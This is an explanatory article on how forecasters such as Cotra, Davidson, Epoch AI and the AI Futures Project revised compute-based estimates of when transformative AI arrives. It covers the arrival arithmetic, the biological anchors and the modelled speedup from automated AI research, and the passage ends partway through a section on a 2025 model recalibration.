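# How forecasters revised their estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI, 2023 to 2026

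## What a compute-based forecast estimates and which parts can be revised

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Since 2020 several groups have tried to forecast when it will arrive by estimating how much computation a developer would need to train such a system and when a developer will have that much. The approach predates the current AI boom. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's operations per second and in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s.

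Five organisations matter most for 2023 to 2026. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report in 2020 and Tom Davidson's takeoff model in 2023. Cotra's report estimated the computation needed from comparisons with biology. Epoch AI, a research group, measures how fast computing and algorithms improve, and built GATE, an economic model of automation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has published a series of forecasting models since April 2025. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pools its users' predictions.

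### Training compute, effective compute and the requirement

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes this total from hardware capacity, which it measures in operations per second. According to *GATE* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's model, one NVIDIA H100, a chip that cost about $30,000, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year. About 3,300 of these chips running at full speed for a year would therefore perform 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

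Forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large. An increase from 10^26 to 10^29 is three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Besides hardware and spending, a compute-based forecast also estimates algorithmic progress, in which researchers find methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* puts this progress at a factor of about three a year. The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 9 to 16 months, a factor of between 1.7 and 2.5 a year. A raw count of operations does not measure this progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote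 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 methods achieving as much as ten with 2020 methods. The figure depends heavily on the base year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 counts as about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, nearly three orders of magnitude more.

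The compute requirement is a forecast's estimate of the effective compute needed to train an AI that reaches a stated milestone. It rests on a strong assumption, which Davidson spells out. The assumption is that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous amount, would have been enough to train a human-level system with the ideas of 2020 and a few years of experimenting, and that everything researchers have learned since only reduces the amount needed. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a different kind of idea, one that no amount of compute could replace, has no reason to accept any value for the requirement.

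Even forecasters who accept the assumption have trouble measuring effective compute. *GATE* acknowledges that a single number for algorithmic progress cannot capture improvements that help more at one scale than at another, and that the model leaves out the supply of data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raise a more basic problem. Saying that a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of three requires a test of when two models are equally capable, so effective compute is undefined until someone picks a measure of capability. Kaplan discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before any further training and therefore excludes what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Two groups using different measures can assign different effective compute to the same model without either making a calculation error.

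### The arrival formula

With these quantities in hand the forecast is, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts it, a matter of "simple division":

**years to arrival = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of today's largest training run) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year**

Both amounts must be measured in effective compute with the same base year. Davidson splits the speed in the denominator into growth in spending on the largest training run, in FLOP per dollar, and in software efficiency. These three quantities are multiplied together, so their growth rates in orders of magnitude add.

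Suppose that today's largest run is 10^26 FLOP and take today's algorithms as the base, so that effective and physical compute start out equal.

| Requirement | Distance | Wait at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Wait at 1 order of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 10 orders of magnitude | 20 years | 10 years |
| 10^32 FLOP | 6 orders of magnitude | 12 years | 6 years |

Cutting the compute requirement by a factor of ten thousand shortens the wait by eight years if effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, but by only four years if it grows by 1. Doubling the growth rate halves the wait whatever the requirement is. Both rates are close to actual estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), while Epoch AI's data gave 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude).

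Actual forecasts differ from the table in two ways. First, the speed of growth can change. A company can quickly raise its share of the world's AI chips, but not past the whole supply, so growth in Davidson's simplest calculation starts at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falls to 0.4. Second, nobody knows the inputs well enough to use single values. Forecasters therefore give each input a probability distribution, draw thousands of combinations at random and record the date each one produces (a Monte Carlo simulation), so the result is a spread of dates.

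### When AI speeds up AI research

The division assumes that people and money set the pace of progress. If AI systems do part of the research, progress speeds up before the requirement is reached.

In the 10^32 case, growth of half an order of magnitude a year gives a wait of twelve years. Suppose spending and hardware together contribute 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms contribute the other 0.25, and AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress halfway through the six orders of magnitude. The first three orders of magnitude still take six years, but the last three come at 0.75 a year and take four, so the total wait falls to ten years. If the speedup is tenfold, the second half takes about thirteen months and the total is a little over seven years. No speedup can shorten the six years before it begins, so forecasts depend heavily on when automation starts to help, as well as on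 how much it eventually helps.

Davidson's model estimates the size of the effect when the help builds up gradually. He defines the effective FLOP gap as the ratio between the effective compute needed for AI that could perform all cognitive tasks and that needed for AI that could perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, which takes eight years to cross at an average of half an order of magnitude a year. Treating bottlenecks in human investment more carefully raises this to about twelve years. Letting AI automate research and the wider economy along the way brings it down to about five.

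How much speedup to expect from a given amount of automation is where much of the modelling dispute lies. *GATE* uses a standard equation from growth economics:

**growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ**

Here S is current efficiency, I is research investment, and θ, φ and λ are constants. When φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and a one-off doubling of research effort raises growth only temporarily. The AI Futures Project discovered that its April 2025 model had left this out, so a permanent doubling of research effort doubled the growth rate permanently.

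Experiments also limit the pace of AI progress, because they need chips as well as people. So coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, is different from the factor by which it speeds up AI progress. A company whose programmers work twice as fast may still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

### Three places to revise a forecast

Forecasters can revise the compute requirement, the growth rate, or the modelled speedup from automated research. Readers cannot tell from a headline date alone which of these changed.

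The change from Cotra's report to Davidson's is the clearest example of a forecast date moving without a change in the estimated training requirement. Davidson kept Cotra's probability distribution for that requirement, but his median year for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's report. The ten-year difference arose because he allowed for more spending on the largest training run, included the speedup from automation, and considered that developers might reach full automation sooner by using very large amounts of compute to run models.

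Revising the speedup can move a forecast date in either direction. When the AI Futures Project replaced its first model in December 2025, its date for an AI that surpasses the best human programmers moved about five years later, and roughly two of those years came from modelling a weaker speedup. Eleven months later, a higher estimate of the speedup was the biggest single reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate, and worked out that AI was already speeding progress up 1.7-fold, more than even their most aggressive forecaster had thought at all likely by then. The measurement is rough. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to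 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Some revisions are hard to classify as changes to either the compute requirement or the growth rate. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered the time horizon that he thought an AI would need for fully automated coding from three years to one, at an 80% success rate. That is a change to the requirement. He also shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. This change to a growth rate can also lower the requirement, because the project's model uses the time horizon trend to work out how much effective compute automated coding requires. If horizons double faster while effective compute grows as before, each doubling takes less effective compute.

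### Which milestone, and which statistic

Two forecasts with different dates may not disagree at all, because they may be about different events.

| Milestone | What it takes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | An effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Full automation | AI that could readily take over all cognitive tasks, with enough computing power to run the copies (in *GATE*, essentially all tasks in the economy) | Davidson; *GATE* |
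| Superhuman coder | An AI that does any coding task of the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply | The *AI 2027* models |
| Automated coder | An AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools | The AI Futures Project since December 2025 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automated researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | The AI Futures Project |
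| Top-expert-dominating AI | An AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI Futures Project |

The gaps between these can be wide. Around the start of 2026, Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2032 for the automated coder and of January 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI. Wording alone can produce a much wider gap. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and of 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. It is hard to see why those two events would be 69 years apart, so the survey is probably better evidence about how people answer such questions than about AI.

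It also matters whether a forecast is reported as a modal year, which is the single most likely one, or as a median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The two differ because the distributions have a long tail of late dates. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. In a distribution of that shape, the most likely year usually falls well before the median.

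The date a model gives when every input is set to its median often differs from the median date of the full simulation. Davidson's model gives about five years for going from 20% to full automation at his best-guess inputs, but a median of about three years across the simulation. Part of the reason is that the effective FLOP gap between 20% and full automation can't be larger than the total gap between today's compute and the requirement for full automation, so any draw with a low requirement rules out a large effective FLOP gap.

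The last part is the all-things-considered forecast, which is the forecaster's own final distribution after adjusting the model's output. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. For top-expert-dominating AI, his forecast was instead about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

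In January 2026, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers wrongly compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median inputs, as the AI Futures Project explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for top-expert-dominating AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

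Forecasts can also differ in their assumptions about policy. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns by governments or companies, and some of its forecasters had made assumptions that contradicted what its documentation implied. Since then, it has given dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

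## Open Philanthropy's biological anchors and Ajeya Cotra's later revisions

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risks of transformative AI, she explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She quantified transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which would mean the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

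### The anchors and the 2020 forecast

Nobody has trained transformative AI, so nobody can measure how much compute it needs. Cotra therefore chose six biological quantities that might be comparable. The table gives rounded values, assuming 2020 algorithms.

| Biological anchor | Where the number comes from | Rough FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes between birth and adulthood | 10^24 | 5% |
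| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and examples lasting a generation | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-sized model, with examples lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-sized model, with examples lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
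| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. That was only three times or so what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The evolution anchor multiplies 10^25 operations a second, for all the nervous systems alive at one time, by 10^16 seconds. (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives 10^45 for this anchor, but Cotra's multiplication comes to 10^41.)

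The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and all use the same formula:

**training compute = operations per second × number of training examples × seconds per example**

For the first term, Cotra assumed about ten times the brain's rate, or 10^16 FLOP per second. For the second, she extrapolated from how much data existing models of different sizes needed, which gave a median of 22 trillion examples. The third term, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. This is about a second for predicting the next word and months for a business plan. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range on a logarithmic scale, the three terms multiply to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Each step from short to medium to long multiplies the total by a thousand.

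Cotra gave every anchor a wide probability distribution and combined the distributions according to the weights. To turn the resulting compute requirement into a date, she made three assumptions. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and this amount would double every 2.5 years. Algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of US GDP. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own view at the time was close to this.

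### The 2022 update

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave a 15% chance of it arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her estimate of how capable a model must be to be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI that speeds up AI development would soon produce AI that can automate science. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the whole field progress ten times as fast would reduce that to one year. A model for a single field could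 also be smaller than one for every field.

The lower bar also weakened the argument for long horizons. Cotra had thought a model might need compute-intensive long-horizon training to learn how to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly. Her 2022 update reports hardly any evidence that this kind of learning had come to require less compute. She changed her mind because she thought an AI working on AI code might not need it. She therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, with a horizon of one second instead of the short-horizon anchor's 32 seconds. This lowers the compute requirement by one and a half orders of magnitude.

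Besides the compute requirement, Cotra revised her estimate of how fast compute would become available. She found that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. Correcting it brings the forecast forward once, by about two years if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. She also accepted, partly because of Davidson's research, that rising investment and partial automation would make hardware and software improve faster than the old trends. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and models had exceeded forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks.

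Cotra also saw some evidence for later dates. Companies had been slower than she expected to build useful products on language models. And the Chinchilla study of 2022 had found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, while she had assumed a slower rise. Her reading of Chinchilla puzzled some readers, since the study had found a more efficient way to train. Both inferences are valid, depending on how seriously one takes the comparison with the brain. If the brain fixes the model's size, needing more data for that size means needing more compute. Her readers' inference follows if the goal is instead a given level of performance, which more efficient training can reach with less compute.

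A reader also asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. The reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data suggested a doubling time of one year. The update kept the 2.5-year figure, which turned out to matter more than anything Cotra had changed.

### The 2023 exchange with Kokotajlo and Erdil

*AI Timelines*, a three-hour written debate from November 2023, used a different milestone: AI able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median of four years (roughly 2027). Cotra's median was 13 years (roughly 2036), and that of Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, was 40 years (roughly 2063).

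Cotra and Kokotajlo both thought in terms of compute requirements, but his distribution was centred a few orders of magnitude below hers. He had lost confidence in the comparison with the brain, and he thought developers could do nearly all the training on short tasks and add a little long-horizon training at the end. His example was 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, followed by 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a next-moment example lasts about a second, each part comes to 10^14 seconds of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the compute needed. If all 100 trillion examples had to last a million seconds, training would take a million times as much compute as the short tasks alone.

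By then Cotra mostly agreed. She said the right question was how many more jumps like those between successive GPT models it would take to reach transformative AI, and that language models trained on short tasks, plus a lot of tinkering, now looked like the default route. She called this the biggest adjustment in her updated forecast. Her median was longer because she was unsure how much tinkering and extra scale the route needed. Models were poor at learning new things from what they read while working, and they broke down on strange or hostile inputs. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had imagined. Cotra thought four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4 sounded about right for an AI that could do a remote engineer's job at ten times human speed, but Kokotajlo doubted that figure.

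Much also depended on whether AI would reach the milestone before the supply of chips slowed the growth of training runs. Cotra expected that slowdown once runs cost tens of billions of dollars, and she gave AI about a 25% chance of reaching the milestone first. Kokotajlo thought AI was more likely than not to do so.

Erdil disagreed more fundamentally. He doubted that compute was the right thing to count, so no estimate of the compute requirement could have settled the disagreement. He gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured most of what mattered, and said that if he were sure it did, his dates would be close to Cotra's. If it did not, he saw no clear route to the milestone and defaulted to much longer timescales, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years.

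Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Erdil stretched his whole forecast because big projects take longer than planned, even when planners expect delays. Kokotajlo replied that this rule applies to plans, not to trends, and that forecasters don't halve the slope of a steady exponential as a precaution. He would add only about three years.

Events have so far gone faster than Erdil expected. In his median scenario, individual AI companies would earn about $30 billion a year after ten years. By early 2025, a commenter on the exchange calculated that OpenAI's growth would take it to that figure in about three years. Erdil then cut ten years from his median. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert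 before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

### From compute to measured performance, 2025 and 2026

Cotra returned to the 2023 exchange in a comment from around the start of 2025. Her timelines had become substantially shorter, though she gave no year and did not mention the compute requirement. The milestone she had in mind was AI that multiplies the labour going into AI research tenfold. She had helped to fund a benchmark of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI agents to master it in two to three years. They were on course to do it in one to one and a half. But nobody had yet built an assistant good enough to book her flights. If one had existed, Cotra wrote, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's, whose median was still 2027.

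In October 2025, Cotra told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that AI might soon automate AI research and set off very rapid progress. She was then an adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and joined METR soon afterwards.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026, published on 14 January, included a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that a company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by only 25%. She also predicted that the best model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, would reach 24 hours by December. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the time-horizon forecast much too conservative. METR had just estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours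 by the end of the year. She had based the 24-hour forecast on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, but extrapolating from the pace in 2025 alone would have given 54 hours.

This did not change her 10% estimate. Other forecasters had told her in January that it was a little high, and the new result made it seem reasonable to her again. Cotra still thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI seemed weaker than people at research judgement, but she could no longer find a trend that would rule out 2026. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), published that February, she had argued that the important disagreement was now about how fast the world would change after general AI arrived, rather than when it would arrive. Many people who expect general AI within a few years also expect the physical world to change slowly afterwards,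 and so are not very worried.

On 6 November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI must be speeding up researchers if overall progress has doubled. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. If algorithmic progress has sped up but the growth of training compute has not, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both labour and computing for experiments, and if the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have sped up four to nine times, the square of two to three. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settled on a speedup of about ten times, with a wide margin. Anthropic's staff had informally guessed twelve times.

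The result also corrects Cotra's 2022 argument, which used an example that assumed AI would make *progress* ten times as fast. A reader objected at the time that computing power, as well as human labour, limits AI research. By her 2026 arithmetic, a tenfold speedup in *labour* only doubles the pace of progress. Even so, she wrote that the finding, taken naively, implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She did not present that extrapolation as her own median forecast.

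### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

In a February 2026 retrospective, Alexander attributes the error to the growth rate of effective compute, which Cotra estimated at 3.6-fold a year but which was 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, coincidentally matching Cotra's figure for everything combined. Alexander took the comparison from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model.

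Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in Cotra's forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but according to the data they tripled each year. Her forecast implied that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year, closer to the measured 3.6-fold. This supports Alexander's claim that correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have brought the forecast close to current ones.

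Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012, and counted the operations this took. The newest needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to roughly 2.5 years. She reasoned that researchers had optimised directly for narrow benchmarks like this one, which nobody could do for transformative AI, and that a transformative model might need progress on several separate problems at once.

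A halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, so roughly 30% of the shortfall in this input came from Cotra's adjustment and 70% from the study itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and is slow on easy targets because researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet was an easy target. Cotra had been worried about a bias in the opposite direction. She had also written that, of her four main inputs, she had spent the least time on this one. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of her changes in 2022 simply increased that rate.

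Alexander also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. He says one could keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, and get almost the same date. He doesn't show a calculation, but we can do a rough one from the table above if we treat each anchor as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

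| Anchors kept (plus the 10% for "none is enough") | Median requirement | Chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 10^34.4 | 12% |
| Without lifetime and evolution | 10^34.1 | 9% |
| Medium-horizon only | 10^34.9 | 2% |

He is right about the median, which moves by at most half an order of magnitude, less than a year of growth at Cotra's rate. But the early tail, which people worried about short timelines needed to know, changes more. With only the medium-horizon anchor, the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough falls by a factor of about seven.

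The medium-horizon anchor is also not obviously the one to keep. Alexander rules out a horizon of seconds because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds, and transformative AI has not arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of task that a trained model can finish, which is what METR measures. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word now complete tasks lasting hours, which if anything favours the short-horizon anchor, and Cotra had been moving towards it since 2022. Replacing medium with short lowers the requirement by three orders of magnitude, or more than five years at her growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. Changing the growth rate makes a larger difference of about ten years, since going from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

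### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new paradigm, which no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, to make the calculation irrelevant. Extrapolating engine power in 1900 would not have shown when aeroplanes would fly. He added that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

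Alexander replies that no such break has happened. He counts two changes in the trends: training runs began growing faster from about 2010, and models that reason at length before answering arrived around 2024. He thinks the second change was too small to disrupt a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect arrival dates before 2050, although the existing paradigm brought them forward.

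The reply is convincing about growth in compute but less informative about the anchors, which are still mostly untested. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 is equivalent to nearly 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Developers have therefore far exceeded the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, but they are still more than one order of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor and more than four below the medium-horizon anchor. At the measured growth rate, they would reach the short-horizon anchor around the start of 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor around 2031. If Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast is right, even the short-horizon anchor was slightly too high.

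Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the elaborate model rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue, because any compute requirement becomes affordable after enough decades of cheaper chips. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that it is still useful to work out what follows from them. He added that transformative AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. Nostalgebraist's broader point was that one or two loosely chosen inputs decided the result. He briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as an example, and that was the input that later turned out to be wrong.

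About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used probability distributions for the compute requirement but single values for algorithmic progress and the falling price of compute. The model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast.

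Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but still thought the report useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he conceded that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra had modelled, and that data, suitable training environments or new ideas might matter more than compute. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, the anchors leave out factors that will almost certainly be important. They can show when compute will be so plentiful that a lack of it is no longer a good reason to expect efforts to build transformative AI to fail. On Cotra's trends, by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and by 2100 they could afford to repeat evolution.

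He used this to derive a probability for each date and a range outside which he would find it hard to understand someone's reasoning.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

This is a better use of the anchors than reading off a median, because they mainly provide evidence against a late arrival, which would be surprising if compute were plentiful. They do little to rule out an early arrival even when compute is scarce, since someone could find a method that needs less of it. Karnofsky's 50% upper bound for 2036 was therefore the weakest of his bounds. Within about two years, Cotra's median for automating remote work had reached 2036.

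## Tom Davidson's takeoff model and its 2025 recalibration

Cotra asked when transformative AI would arrive, whereas the model Tom Davidson published at Open Philanthropy in 2023 was built to estimate how long takeoff would last. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. To estimate its length, he had to simulate how partly capable AI affects the economy and AI research, and the simulation also gives arrival dates. Epoch AI wrote the code, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the settings.

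Davidson set the compute requirement for full automation at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times Cotra's median, because full automation is a stricter standard than transformative AI. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. An AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could finish adapting within a year.

### Evidence for the effective FLOP gap

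Davidson's best guess was that AI that could do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 FLOP, which put the effective FLOP gap at four orders of magnitude. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible because the evidence conflicted.

| Evidence | Davidson's reading | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI | Even 300 times more effective compute than the best models of the time, about 10^27 FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of tasks | Under 9 |
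| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Training compute rose 300-fold, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size and IQ | A brain ten times larger would add about 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
| Horizon length | Ten-second training examples might be enough for 20% of tasks, while the rest need examples lasting a month | Over 5 |
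| Cost of reorganising work | If automating part of a job is awkward, AI that can do part of it is nearly good enough to do all of it | Smaller |

The brain comparison is the weakest of these. It extrapolates from small differences between people to a tenfold difference, an extrapolation Davidson calls heroic. It also doesn't account for AI being much better at some tasks than others, so a limited system could automate many tasks long before it could do everything.

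In the model, going from automating about 1% of tasks to 20% takes another two orders of magnitude of compute. Going from almost no automation to full automation therefore takes six, from 10^30 to 10^36 FLOP.

### How automation speeds up research

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up the share of tasks that AI can then automate. It uses that share to calculate how much hardware and software improve and how much spending grows before the next step.

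Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks. Researchers move to the other half and can put twice as much work into each remaining task. If AI at least keeps up on its own half, research output doubles. Companies can also run far more AI workers than they ever had people, which raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. For an automated share *s*, Davidson's best guess is:

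**1 ÷ (1 − s) ≤ increase in research output ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − s)³**

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, and hardware research needs equipment, so even unlimited AI labour would not make either infinitely fast.

More research then increases effective compute. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar in hardware, but only 1.25 doublings of efficiency in software. Investment also jumps when AI can automate 6% of the economy, a point he calls "wake-up". After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

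In the simulations, automation makes progress from 20% to 100% about 2.5 times faster. Davidson found that a very simple model gives the same result. If progress runs at a speed of 1/x, where x is the fraction remaining, the last 80% takes 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units of time, compared with 0.8 units at a constant speed of 1.

### Where the date of 2040 comes from

With best-guess inputs, Davidson's model reaches full automation in 2044. He then allowed for a trade-off between the compute used to train an AI system and the compute used to run it. A developer can train a smaller system and let it think for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. OpenAI had found that choosing among 100 solutions improved a system's mathematics as much as making the system 30 times larger. Davidson thought this trade-off could cut the training compute needed by one to three orders of magnitude,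 which makes the central date about five years earlier, at about 2040. The median of the full simulation is 2043.

The simulation's 10th percentile was late 2029, and its 90th was 2100 or later. Davidson also ran it with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, for readers who thought his own was too high. This moved the median date from 2043 to late 2033, about two years earlier for each order of magnitude cut from the requirement.

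### Crox's two changes

In 2025 John Crox updated the interactive model in two steps, after discussing the work with Davidson. He first corrected the growth rate of effective compute, which was about 2.5-fold a year at the original settings. Epoch AI's data showed training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make about twelvefold.

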